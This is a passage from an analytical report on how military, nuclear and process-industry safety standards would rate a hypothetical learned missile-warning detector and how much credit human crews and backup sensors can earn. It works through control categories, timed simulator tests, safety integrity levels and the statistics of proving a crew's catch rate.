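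Now suppose that several other sensors watch for the same missiles and send their results to separate displays. The detector then fits category 3, because it informs a critical decision and the system has other mechanisms for detecting its errors. The illustrative index falls to 2. A radar that could contradict the detector would count as one such mechanism, but the definition requires several. The crew are a poor candidate for a second mechanism because they are not independent of the detector.

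An argument for category 4 also fits the wording well. If the detector reports a launch that did not happen and nobody acts, there is no retaliatory strike. Avoiding the accidental war requires no action, so the detector is "influential" and its illustrative index is 3. The argument fails if "safety-related" has the meaning that the Department gives it, because information about an incoming nuclear attack is plainly safety-critical. It also depends on the assumption that the crew's natural response to a reported attack is to do nothing.

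The category is less debatable when the detector misses a launch. People will take shelter only if someone raises the alarm, and the crew has no reason to raise it if the detector stays silent. If the crew depends on the detector, it belongs in category 2, with an illustrative index of 1. If several independent sensors could raise the alarm instead, it belongs in category 3, with an index of 2. Category 4 does not apply because people have to act to limit the harm.

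The best reading of the standard therefore gives the detector an illustrative index of 1, or 2 if several independent sensors back it up. Even if an analyst could justify calling a false launch report "influential", the software would still have an index of 1 or 2 because of the risk of a missed launch.

Less analysis is required at each step from index 1 to index 3. At index 1, someone must analyse the code and might well notice a sign error that makes the software plot launches in the wrong hemisphere. Index 2 doesn't require code analysis, so the team relies on the design analysis and the tests to expose the error. Index 3 doesn't require analysis of the code or the detailed design, including how the software handles a noisy image from a failing camera.

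All three indices require in-depth safety testing. For a learned detector, this may be the most useful of the required tasks, because testing it on images of sunlit cloud is more likely than reading its code to reveal that it mistakes glints for missiles. Moving the detector from index 1 to index 3 would mainly weaken the search for design errors, and might have little effect on how often it misclassifies glints.

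### Why the military ranks software by control

If severity alone set the index, developers would have to analyse the code of every program that could contribute to a single death. On a warship, that might include both the software that aims a gun and the software that suggests which radar contact to look at first. Safety engineers are scarce, and it makes sense to assign them to the gun software, because a wrong command moves the barrel before a sailor can check it the way he could check a suggestion.

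The software's degree of control is also easier to establish than the operator's reliability. Engineers can tell from a design whether a second party must complete a command and whether other sensors exist. They seldom know how often a tired operator misreads a screen, and they don't need to know this to rate control.

Under this method, having an operator also does little by itself to lower the software's criticality level. If a function's failure could be catastrophic and the operator must react immediately to a display, the level is not reduced. If the operator makes a considered decision, the level is reduced only when the system also has redundant protection. Apart from the doubtful use of category 4, the reduction is due to the other equipment.

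This fits the Department's general view of people as a safeguard. It ranks removing the hazard as the most effective protection, followed by design changes, engineered safety features and warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone when the harm could be catastrophic or critical. A missile crew with good training and a checklist but no second sensor would be doing roughly that.

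### Describing the operator generously

Engineers choose a category from a description of how people will use the software, and that description is easy to change. One programme office might write that the crew "must verify and report each detection within two minutes", while another could describe the same screen in the same room by writing that the detector "provides supplementary information to trained analysts, who form their own assessment". The first description points to index 1 and the second to index 3, which does not require analysis of design and code.

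The second description also lowers the default risk for skipped work from high to medium, so the programme no longer needs the users' formal agreement to accept it. The users would have to live with the detector's errors, but they lose some of their say because the description overstates how independently they work.

The developer and the customer may both welcome a description of the software that reduces the work to be done and paid for. This objection is based on the wording of the standard, and only a review of real programmes would show how often developers and customers exploit that wording.

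The Department has some protection against this, because a programme needs formal approval to alter the definitions or the matrix. Under the standard's guidance, a tailored matrix should require at least as much work as the original. The joint services' guide lets a programme tailor the detailed tasks if the customer and the developer both approve. But a programme that describes its operators generously can move its software to a different row without altering the matrix.

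A better defence is the rule that programmes must validate, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that every risk-reduction measure they select works. If a programme claims that the crew will catch false launch reports, it should have to show that they do. This would close much of the gap if engineers applied the rule when choosing the control category. However, the joint services' guide puts that choice in the requirements and preliminary design phases, before there is a finished detector to test with a crew. The standard doesn't expressly require engineers to test a display with operators before placing it in category 3 or 4.

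The description can also become false after the detector enters service. A crew that consults every source in its first month may come to rely on the detector a year later, after it has been right many times. The Department tells programmes to watch for changes in users, interfaces and missions throughout a system's life. It also advises them to reconsider control categories when they connect older software to a larger network of systems. If a command centre began sending the detector's reports straight to a display for senior commanders, the detector's original category might no longer be right.

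A similar problem appears at the end of the process, when engineers judge how much risk the software contributes. In an optional table in the standard, the rating depends on how many independent interlocks or human actions would remain between a software defect and a catastrophe. The risk is serious with one, medium with two, and low with three.

The detector's reports pass through a crew, senior commanders and a national leader. An analyst who counted these as three human actions could rate the software's contribution as low, even though the Department's main risk matrix never rates a catastrophic hazard below medium unless engineers eliminate it. But if all three rely on the same mistaken report, they are closer to one barrier than to three, and the risk is serious. The table clearly requires interlocks to be independent, but it is less clear whether human actions must be independent too.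 For this detector they should be, because a commander who has seen only the word "launch" knows no more than the crew did.

### Machine learning and the unfinished revision

The Department wrote the control categories for software programmed by hand, and the 2012 standard has no guidance on machine learning. Green (2023) made this point in a conference talk, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, which gave his own views rather than the Pentagon's. He drew on work by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School on the safety of AI that helps people make decisions in war.

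In Green's account, Johnson traces the hazards of such aids to causes that a code review could easily miss. The training data may leave out unusual situations or carry wrong labels, and conditions in service may overwhelm the system. She also lists problems of trust and operator errors. An attack that looks unlike any test firing would be one such unusual situation, and the detector could miss it under any control category.

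Johnson's remedies include keeping people able to override the system and operate it manually. Under the standard, this could take software out of the autonomous category by giving somebody a real chance to step in. This is a sounder way to lower the software's level of control than rewriting the operator's job description, because it changes the system itself. But the missile detector has no controls to override, so its crew can only disbelieve it, and they need other evidence to do that.

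She also suggests designing AI to detect when its predictions are uncertain and alert the operator. That would help with a faint smudge that the detector scored at 0.5, but not with a glint scored at 0.9, because the wrong prediction would have a high confidence score.

The Navy has also tried changing the tasks. Green described guidelines by Bruce Nagy, of the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, that set out fourteen level-of-rigour tasks for AI. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, almost the same stages as in the 2012 standard. Which tasks developers perform depends on how much confidence they need in the AI. Nagy's worked example concerns delivery robots and route planners, so it doesn't settle how to classify a display that informs a crew.

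The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. According to Green, its cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI. The draft was to include a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished. They might have settled whether having an operator should lower the criticality of a learned detector that only advises as much as it does for conventional software.

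In February 2021, the Pentagon's standardisation officials decided to set up a joint working group to consider whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that the group identified 31 outside standards, found only one worth a full evaluation and rejected it.

The Department issued an amendment, Change 1, in September 2023. Hales said it was meant to add requirements for reducing harm to civilians in military operations, and the changes she listed do not alter the software control categories or the matrix. The new definition of civilian harm covers deaths and injuries that result from military operations during hostilities. This may make it slightly easier to apply the standard to a mistaken strike, but it doesn't help determine how much control a warning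 display has.

DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. If the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare 882F in stages, and 882G might follow. Their briefing did not describe what 882F would require for AI.

882F does not appear to have been issued. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1 as the current version in June 2026. Meanwhile, parts of the military have worked on their own methods. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (2024) presents one from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which has to certify new systems quickly and with limited resources. Until a successor is issued,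 a programme that uses the standard for a learned detector has to fit the detector into the 2012 categories or get approval for a tailored version of the standard.

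## Nuclear power's rule that operator credit must be demonstrated

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a nuclear plant's owner rely on operators in an accident, but expects the owner to time them in a simulator first. In aviation, specialists can often decide by judgement that pilots will cope. A plant's owner may also start from judgement, but credit for operator actions depends on how crews respond to alarms in the simulator.

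The procedure grew out of a worry about software. When several channels of an analogue protection system failed together, engineers could usually assume a slow cause, such as corrosion. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) explained that this assumption no longer holds once the systems contain software. Four computers running the same program can all fail at the same instant. Plant owners wanted to know whether operators could serve as the backup and how quickly they would have to act.

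The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Room* (2008) expanded the agency's interim guidance to include a process for crediting operators. *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014) then announced a permanent version, Appendix 18-A of the Standard Review Plan, the handbook NRC staff use to review applications. The NRC replaced the appendix with Attachment A of *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), which extended the process from software failures to manual actions in general. Applicants may use another method but must explain how it meets the regulations.

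### From an estimate to a timed crew

After a pipe breaks, pumps can keep the reactor cool with water from a tank. Before the tank runs dry, the pumps must switch to the water that has collected at the bottom of the building. The NRC reported that at one US plant, this switchover combined automatic valve movements with more than ten manual actions, which operators began when an alarm showed that the tank was low.

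The owner first works out the time available and the time required. The time available comes from an analysis of the plant, in this case how long the tank will last. The time required covers everything the operators must do, including noticing the alarm, choosing a procedure, checking valves and talking to each other. Analysts can estimate the time for each step from interviews, past events, mock-ups, computer models or panels of experts. The NRC warns that experts may be biased, and asks for structured methods that limit the bias and show how uncertain the estimates are.

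The US industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives time intervals that, according to GlobalSpec, are the minimum a plant's design must allow before anyone may take credit for operators' actions. The NRC accepts the standard's way of breaking a task into steps but cautions that its times came from analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones.

The analyst may count only the alarms, displays and equipment that would still work during the accident. The analyst must also assume the smallest crew that the plant's licence allows, unless the owner can justify relying on extra people and includes the time to call them in. The time available must exceed the time the crew needs, with a margin that covers the uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake.

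A separate group of operators, engineers and human-factors specialists then checks the estimate, for instance by walking through the steps at a mock-up. The NRC keeps this group apart from the original analysts so that it will notice assumptions they forgot to write down.

Crews take the decisive test in real time in a full simulator of the plant. At an operating plant, every crew takes part, and licensed operators perform the actions that their licences cover. The NRC requires the crews' average time to be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin to be shorter than the time available.

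A hypothetical example shows why the second criterion matters. An analyst estimates that the switchover takes 12 minutes and adds a margin of 8. Five crews then take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 16 minutes, an average of 11.6. If the tank lasts 50 minutes, the owner may take the credit, because even the slowest crew needs only 24 minutes with the margin. If the tank lasts 22 minutes, the estimated 20 minutes, including the margin, is short enough, but the action fails in the simulator because the slowest crew still needs 24.

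When crews fail, the owner has to change the design or the operating strategy and repeat the analysis. If no manual strategy works, the NRC says the owner should consider automating the action.

The owner must also keep checking after the plant has passed. The NRC wants a programme that tracks whether operators can still perform the action and corrects problems promptly, but it does not expect anyone to repeat the full simulator test at intervals. The owner must protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes and ensure that later plant modifications do not undermine the analysis. The NRC also asks owners to train designers about these actions, so that an engineer who moves a valve control knows that the safety case depends on an operator reaching it.

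### The 30-minute figure

Earlier NRC guidance let a plant credit operator action against a software failure if the plant would not need the protective action for at least the first 30 minutes. The current procedure instead applies the 30-minute figure to the gap between the time available for operators to act and the time they require, with closer scrutiny if the gap is less than 30 minutes.

In the example, a tank that lasts 50 minutes leaves a gap of 38 minutes, so the ordinary review applies. A tank that lasts 22 minutes leaves a gap of only 10 minutes. NRC staff would then examine the analysis more closely, and the separate group would have to check it by at least two methods, because a small error in either time could eliminate the gap. Complex actions get the same treatment. The owner must do the evaluation however long the gap is, because the NRC holds that conditions vary too much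 to set a length above which it could be skipped.

A gap below 30 minutes therefore does not rule out credit, and plants have long relied on quick actions. A nuclear industry white paper, on which NRC (2008) staff commented, listed actions that existing licences allowed in under 15 minutes. They included shutting down the reactor by hand after some failures of the automatic shutdown, and stopping the main coolant pumps when the cooling water came too close to boiling.

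The industry also wanted to allow very little time for diagnosis. It argued that if two separate alarms sounded, operators would not doubt them and could go straight to the emergency procedure. The NRC staff answered that instant diagnosis "does not seem realistic", because an accident combined with a software failure would set off a cascade of alarms. They also asked for real-time simulations and an analysis of partial failures, in which only some screens still work.

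The industry's argument has some force in a reactor, where a crew that follows the emergency procedure after a false alarm usually loses little more than some electricity production. It has no force for a missile-warning crew, because their whole task is to decide whether the alarm is false, so an analyst could not leave out diagnosis. Two alarms would not help the crew either if both came from the same detector.

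### How much a passed test proves

The argument for this rule is that it replaces an untested assumption about operators with the result of a test they could have failed. Boeing's assumption about 737 MAX pilots would have been harder to justify under it, because the NRC requires simulations of software failures to include a range of ways in which the software and the operators' displays might go wrong. Boeing's test left out the sensor fault and most of the alerts it would cause. The NRC takes the same approach elsewhere, in its guidance on plant fires, which asks for timed demonstrations in which operators carry out the actions as far as possible.

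But a handful of successful crews cannot show that failure is rare. If crews failed a task 40% of the time, six crews would still all pass about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that crews fail no more than once in 100 attempts, the owner would need about 300 trials without a failure, and no plant runs that many. The simulator test can show that ordinary operators can do the action and that the estimated time was about right, which is close to what the NRC means by "feasible". It is much weaker evidence that the action is "reliable", the NRC's other criterion.

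Operators in a simulator also know that something is about to happen. The NRC notes in its staffing advice that too little work can make operators inattentive in highly automated plants, where they mainly monitor. A missile-warning crew may watch a quiet screen for months, which a scheduled exercise will not reproduce.

These weaknesses limit how much risk reduction an analyst can claim from a test, but they are not a reason to rely on an untested crew instead. An owner who wants stronger evidence can run more trials, including some that the crew does not expect.

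### When operators may back up failed software

Revision 9 of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) covers digital systems whose copies could all fail because of one hidden design mistake. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff explained that nobody can ensure a design is completely free of such failures, and that experience is too limited to estimate their probability reliably. The industry had complained that assuming a probability of 1, or close to it, could distort the results of a risk analysis.

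An owner can avoid the issue by testing the software completely, but the NRC requires the tests to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This is practical for a device with a few switches but impossible for a learned detector, because even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

If the failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and nothing else has been shown to deal with it, the owner needs a "diverse means" of protection. This must do the same job, or a different job that is good enough, and be unlikely to fail for the same reason. It can be a second automatic system or a human action. For a human action, the NRC asks for validation of the kind described in Appendix 18-A, which it still cites by that name. Operators must be able to reach the equipment, and it must work under accident conditions.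 The equipment and displays must also be diverse from the failed system.

The last condition matters if, for example, pressure in the reactor rises and the protection computers fail to shut it down because all four share a programming mistake. An operator could press the shutdown button. But if the pressure reading on the operator's screen passes through the same four computers, it may look normal, and the operator would have no reason to press the button. If the button's signal also passes through those computers, pressing it may do nothing. The operator therefore needs a pressure gauge that does not depend on the computers and a button wired in downstream of them, so that they cannot block its signal.

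The NRC does not require this gauge to meet the highest quality standard or to have its own direct wiring. It cares more that the gauge still works after the mistake that disabled the computers. Separately from any credit for manual action, it requires every control room to have independent and diverse displays for the plant's most important safety functions, unless the owner shows that another arrangement is equally safe. The Commission adopted an earlier form of that requirement in 1993.

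A crew whose only information comes from the missile detector would fail this condition however quickly they responded, like the operator whose pressure reading comes from the failed computers. Extra screens that repeat the detector's output would not help.

The raw infrared image would reveal a coding mistake that plotted a launch in the wrong place, because the image does not pass through that code. But a glint can fool the crew as well as the software. Preckshot lists software diversity and signal diversity as separate attributes. A second detector trained on different examples but fed by the same camera provides some software diversity but no signal diversity, while a radar with its own software provides both.

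Reactor operators also have an advantage over missile crews when a protection system acts by mistake. The NRC notes that operators can normally tell when equipment starts without cause, because instruments on the pump or valve show that it is operating. A false launch report starts no such equipment, so the crew gets no later indication that the report was wrong. The NRC also warns that operators can take longer to sort out a partial failure with a false indication of success than a total failure. A missile crew would face this harder problem if a false report were presented with high confidence.

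Control-room alarm panels are the closest to an advisory detector of the systems the NRC discusses. In the NRC's example, a plant owner replaces old alarm panels with digital ones. If the software fails, the plant's automatic protection still works, but operators may not do what they should. To estimate the added risk, the analyst can assume that the operators fail every time. The analyst can use a lower failure probability if the owner can support it, for example because other indicators would let operators work out the state of the plant.

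The analyst starts by giving the operators no credit and adds some only when they have other information to use. The NRC treats the failure as insignificant only if it adds less than one chance in a million per year of damage to the reactor core and less than one in ten million per year of a large early release of radioactivity. If the first limit were applied to the example detector, which produces about three false reports a year, the people reviewing its reports could let through no more than one false report in three million.

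### Displays that get the highest grade

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the operators' panel showed only that the control system had told the valve to close, but they took it to mean that the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours and part of the core melted. The light controlled no equipment, but it contributed to the accident because the operators acted on it. The NRC's listed requirements for control rooms now include indications for relief and safety valves.

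Regulatory Guide 1.97, the NRC's guide to instruments for monitoring accidents, sorts the measurements operators need into five types, A to E. Type A covers the main information operators need to take specific manual actions that the safety systems require to work and for which the plant has no automatic control. For example, if operators must isolate a leaking steam generator by hand, the readings that show which one is leaking could be Type A.

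The guide's third revision, issued in 1983, places Type A instruments in the most demanding of three design categories. They must survive earthquakes and accident conditions, have backup power, and keep giving operators the information after any single failure. Later revisions rely on the engineering standard IEEE 497 for detailed criteria.

The 1983 revision also requires the plant to give operators more information if two instruments disagree in a way that could lead to the wrong action, so that operators can work out which reading is right. The plant can add a third instrument of the same kind, or one that measures something different but related. A missile crew that saw a launch on one screen and nothing on radar would need the same help.

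The IEC's nuclear standard, 61226, leads to a similar result. Its 2009 edition put a function in Category A, the highest, if it provided the information and controls for specified manual actions needed to bring the plant to a stable, safe state. This approach grades a display by the action that depends on it. The edition also put in Category A any function whose failure or unwanted operation would have unacceptable consequences that no other Category A function would prevent.

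Regulatory Guide 1.97 puts a display in the top type because no automatic action is provided and operators must act themselves. The usual argument for giving advisory software such as the missile detector a lower level relies on the same fact, that the software takes no action and people decide. But when only people can act, everything they do depends on what they see, whereas a bad display may do little harm if automatic protection works without them.

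Under this rule, the top grade is for information that operators need to take a particular, necessary action. The NRC describes alarm systems and large overview screens as outside the safety-related class, although it reviews them because operators use them to diagnose events and decide what to do. An operator may use such a screen constantly even though the plant's safety analysis does not depend on it.

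One could argue for a lower level because Type A concerns actions written into emergency procedures for accidents that engineers have analysed in advance, whereas a missile crew weighs evidence and may choose to do nothing. This argument is weak for a missed launch, because people have to act to limit the harm and need the detector's report to know that they should. It is stronger for a false launch report, because the safe response is to hold back. The IEC's clause on unwanted operation fits a false report better, but it also leads to Category A unless something else of the same grade would stop the harm.

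### Consequence and autonomy

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It proposes managing each AI system according to how serious the consequences of its failure would be and how autonomous it is. A program that summarises maintenance reports would score low on both, and one that ran a reactor's safety systems unaided would score high on both.

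The example detector scores very high on consequence and low on autonomy. The paper sets out principles but does not assign criticality levels, so it leaves open how far low autonomy should offset a severe consequence. The risk is that analysts treat low autonomy as a reason for less rigour, and so credit the crew merely for being there. The same risk affects the US military's control categories.

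The regulators' older rules suggest a way to avoid this. The detector's low autonomy would count in its favour only if the people with the remaining authority could exercise that authority, meaning that they have independent information and have shown in trials that they act on it in time. Otherwise, the detector's report determines the decision in practice, even though the detector is formally advisory.

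### The example detector against each condition

Nuclear power's rules have no authority over missile warning, so what follows is an illustration of how they would work if someone borrowed them.

The first step is to set the time available. For a false launch report, this runs from the detector's report to the moment when commanders stop waiting for the crew's assessment. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the gap between the time available and the time required will be under 30 minutes, and the closest level of review applies.

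Nobody could estimate how long a crew with only the detector's screen would need to discover that there was no launch, so the crew fails at this point. No sequence of steps leads from the word "launch" to that discovery, and the crew would know no more after an hour than after a minute.

A crew with an independent radar can use it to check a warning, but they don't control all of the time the check takes. Suppose commanders want an assessment within five minutes, but a real missile would take eight to climb into the radar's view. When the crew have to report, they can't tell from an empty radar screen whether the warning is false, so even a perfect crew would fail. The system's owner would have to move the radar, find a faster sensor or persuade the commanders to wait.

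If the crew would have enough time to respond, the radar must also be diverse from the detector, with its own sensor, software and display. Engineers would also have to look for easily overlooked shared parts, such as a communications link that carries both reports or a program that merges them before the crew see either.

Every crew would then go into a simulator at minimum staffing. The reports should include glints that the detector scores at 0.9, real launches, and cases where the radar is broken. The claim would fail if any crew passed a false report up the chain in time for commanders to act on it. The test would need real launches because a crew could otherwise do perfectly by dismissing every report.

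If the detector missed a launch, the radar would have to raise its own alarm to start the clock, and the test would be whether the crew believed that alarm while the detector gave none.

Long-term monitoring would take more work than in a power plant. A valve control stays in place until someone moves it, but a learned detector may make different mistakes each time its developers retrain it. Crews might pass their tests with a version that gives false reports for sunlight on cloud, then have to work with one that gives them for forest fires. A new reporting threshold would also change how often crews see false reports. Applying the NRC's requirement that later changes continue to support the analysis would mean retesting crews after many updates.

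When crews fail, the NRC's remedy is to consider automation. That remedy needs care here, because everybody is trying to avoid automating the decision to retaliate. Engineers could instead automate the check, for example by marking a report as unconfirmed until a second sensor agrees. The check would then need its own criticality level, because wrongly holding back a real report would cause a missed launch.

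As an illustration, the detector's function would be Category A on the nuclear scale, and the detector itself would be Class 1 if it is the principal means of reporting launches. The crew's success in the simulator would not change the category under ONR's method, which categorises a function by what would happen if nothing performed it. The NRC gives validated manual action some weight when it decides how significant a system is, but a system that contributes greatly to safety in other ways stays in the highest group.

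When a crew passes, the nuclear plant's owner mainly gains permission to do without a second automatic system. The detector could drop to Class 2 if a Class 1 radar became the principal means of warning and the detector its backup. That would be hard to argue for a satellite detector used because it detects launches before any radar can.

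## Safety integrity levels and the cap on credit for responding to alarms

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants quantify how much an operator contributes to safety, whereas the FAA refuses to estimate how often pilots err and the NRC mainly wants to know whether crews pass a timed test. A process engineer who expects an operator to deal correctly with nine alarms out of ten divides the estimated frequency of the accident by ten, which is usually the largest reduction allowed. To claim a larger one, a company has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system, build it to a safety integrity level (SIL), and show that it performs as claimed.

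The arithmetic comes from two IEC standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) is identical to the first edition of IEC 61511's main part. The SILs given here for the missile detector and its safeguards are illustrative.

### From a tolerable rate to a SIL

Most plants have several safeguards against the same accident. In a refinery, the control system keeps the pressure steady. If it fails, an alarm sounds and an operator closes a valve. If the operator fails too, an automatic system shuts the process down, and a relief valve may open after that. Engineers call each of these a protection layer.

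In a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), analysts estimate how often something starts the accident, divide by a factor for each layer they can credit, and compare the result with the tolerable frequency. If the result is too high, an automatic safety function has to provide the remaining reduction, and the size of that reduction determines the function's SIL.

Suppose engineers have improved the example detector so that it gives one false launch report every five years instead of three a year. Suppose also that a government would tolerate accepting one false report as real every million years. That rate is invented, and a government might well want a lower one. The required reduction is 0.2 per year divided by 0.000001 per year, which is 200,000.

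A second type of sensor, such as a radar, contradicts 99 of every 100 false reports, which gives a factor of 100 and leaves 2,000. The crew reject nine in ten of the false reports that the radar doesn't contradict, which gives a factor of 10 and leaves 200. The engineers assign the remaining 200 to an automatic plausibility check, which withholds a report unless the bright spot climbs and accelerates as a missile would. Since 200 lies between 100 and 1,000, the check's illustrative level is SIL 2. Without credit for the crew, the check would have to provide a factor of 2,000, which is SIL 3.

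| Safeguards credited | Reduction left for the check | Illustrative level of the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | Beyond SIL 4 |
| Crew (10) | 20,000 | SIL 4 |
| Second sensor (100) | 2,000 | SIL 3 |
| Second sensor (100) and crew (10) | 200 | SIL 2 |
| Second sensor (100) and crew (100) | 20 | SIL 1 |

The top two rows are close to unusable. IEC forbids any single function above SIL 4 and tells designers to avoid SIL 4 itself where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. Designers should change the process or add layers instead. Crediting the second sensor with a factor of 100, the top of the SIL 1 band, would require SIL 1 development for the radar and its software.

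Crew credit in this analysis lowers the level of the plausibility check but not that of the detector. The detector starts the accident, so it corresponds to the refinery's control system. IEC lets engineers assume that an ordinary control system, not built to any SIL, fails dangerously as rarely as once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. The detector's claimed rate of one false report in five years is less demanding. On this reading, the detector would need no SIL for its false reports, because the strict requirements all apply to the safeguards around it.

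Improving the detector also keeps the example on the per-demand scale. With three false reports a year, the engineers would have to switch to the hourly scale.

### The limit of ten

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same limit. According to HSE's *Control systems*, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action once in ten demands. HSE thinks a rate as low as one in 100 may be achievable, but only where a company has taken exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training and keeps them under review.

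The factor claimed also determines how a company must build the alarm. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020 and based on the newer edition of IEC 61511, an alarm credited with a factor of up to ten is a "low integrity" function. It needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm, but it does not need a SIL. Above ten, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system, and IEC 61511 applies to all of it. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, uses the same threshold in its definition in *Safety Related Alarm* and includes the operator's action in the calculation.

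HSE's requirements for the larger claim draw on an earlier edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide to alarm design. The company must design the alarm system to SIL 1 or 2 and keep it independent of the process controls, unless those are safety-related too. The alarm must look different from all others, take the highest priority and stay on view while it is active. Operators must have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and be trained in it. The company must also state and verify the workload and performance it claims for them.

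Even a factor of ten in credit for responding to an alarm depends on conditions. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade-press article, traces four of them to American industry bodies: the operator must not have caused the problem, and must have enough time, clear written steps, and a demonstrated ability to detect the alarm and act in time. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016), Colin Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory who helped assess British fuel depots, described how the regulator applies such rules. A protection layer must be complete, which he summed up as "detect – think – do". HSE refuses the credit if the operator relies on the sensor and alarm of the control system that failed, or has other demands on their time.

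A missile crew with only the detector's screen would again get no credit. A crew with a radar might qualify, but they would still struggle to respond in time. William Bridges, a process-safety consultant, gives working figures in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017). He allows five minutes for the decision when the cue is unambiguous and the process simple, and ten when the operator has to work out the cause. He prefers the whole response to take no more than half the time available before the harm becomes unavoidable. He gives no credit if the operator has to diagnose a novel fault.

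When commanders want an answer within five minutes, the crew does not have ten minutes for diagnosis. A false launch report with a cause nobody has seen before is a novel fault, regardless of the crew's training.

A more basic difference is that a refinery operator prevents an accident by acting on a true alarm, while a missile warning crew prevents one by disbelieving a false alarm. The crew must also pass on a true warning, which looks the same on the screen, so no single response is always correct. Process operators also screen out false alarms, and Bridges gives this as one reason to use people instead of an automatic trip, which would shut the plant down needlessly. But the one-in-ten figure describes how often operators fail to carry out a known response, so an analyst who applies it to a crew's judgement about whether an attack is real is guessing.

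### What multiplying takes for granted

Dividing by 100 and then by 10 is correct only if the crew catch nine in ten of the false reports that the radar has failed to contradict, which are the hard ones to catch. In 99 cases out of 100, the radar screen is empty and a reasonably careful crew will see that something is wrong. In the remaining case, the radar also seems to show a missile, or is broken, so the crew lack the evidence they would normally use.

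Suppose a crew reject nearly every false report that the radar contradicts, but only one in five of those it doesn't. They would reject more than 99 in 100 false reports overall, yet they would multiply the radar's factor of 100 by only 1.25. The plausibility check would then have to provide a factor of 1,600, and its illustrative level would be SIL 3 again. The calculation should use the crew's catch rate when the other safeguards have already failed, which an average over all false reports doesn't show.

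A shared cause that defeats every safeguard at once can do more damage than a weakness in one layer. If one false report in 1,000 came from exercise data fed into the live network by mistake, the radar display, the plausibility check and the crew would all receive data showing a convincing attack, and none of them could reject it. With one false report every five years, this would happen once in 5,000 years on average, which is 200 times the tolerable rate. Neither a better check nor a higher SIL would help. To meet the target, causes that defeat every safeguard together must account for fewer than one false report in 200,000.

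IEC requires engineers to assess, in words or in numbers, whether the layers are independent, diverse and physically separate. They must also show that failures affecting more than one layer are rare enough for the risk reduction they need. This would be hard to show for the plausibility check in the example if it used the same satellite images as the detector, since a failing camera could cause errors in both.

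If the crew, a senior commander and a national leader each counted as a protection layer that cut risk tenfold, together they would cut it by a factor of 1,000. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, reject this kind of calculation for process plants. They assume that if one person in a workgroup makes the mistake that starts an accident, nobody else in the group can count as protection against it. The group includes supervisors, because trust builds up quickly, and it usually includes seemingly separate departments such as maintenance and operations.

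Under their test, a group counts as separate if it shares no staff with the other group, has an incentive to find that group's mistakes, and has records showing that it finds them. Commanders who rely on the crew's report would not count as separate. Analysts can estimate how much one person's error raises the chance of another's, and the formulas for this belong with the evidence on how people behave.

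### Proving a catch rate

Bridges reports that some companies claim the factor of ten because they have a procedure and a training programme. He objects that nobody would accept such evidence for a valve, and prefers to test the response directly.

The number of trials needed follows from probability. If a crew catch exactly 90% of false reports, the chance that they catch 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So if a crew make no errors in 29 trials, an analyst can be 95% confident that their true catch rate is at least 90%, because a worse crew would do this less than one time in 20. The same calculation for a catch rate of 99% gives 299 trials, hence the figure of about 300 for reactor crews. Each further tenfold reduction in the share of false reports missed requires about ten times as many trials.

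| Catch rate to prove, at 95% confidence | Factor it supports | Trials with no errors | Trials if one error occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 100 | 299 | 473 |

These tests are hard even for good crews. A crew that catches 95% of false reports, and so deserves the factor of ten, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without an error. It would need a true rate of nearly 98% to have an even chance. The owner can plan a longer series that allows an error or two, but has to decide this beforehand, because adding trials until the crew passes would invalidate the statistics.

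Trials take little time in a chemical plant. Bridges describes sites where a supervisor handed a randomly chosen operator a card naming an alarm, then timed the response. A test took about 15 minutes, and all the operators passed. For a plant with 20 operators and 130 critical alarms, he calculates that a sample of 131 tests a year would be enough if the alarms and operators are similar. This would take about one hour per operator.

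A card can't be used to test a missile crew, because it would give them the diagnosis they are supposed to make. Bridges notes that even his plant tests did not measure whether operators would notice the alarm. A fair trial has to reproduce everything that a launch report sets off. If each trial took a crew of four two hours, 29 trials would take 232 hours of crew time and 299 would take nearly 2,400, not counting the time of the staff who run the simulator. Trials with real launches would add to the total.

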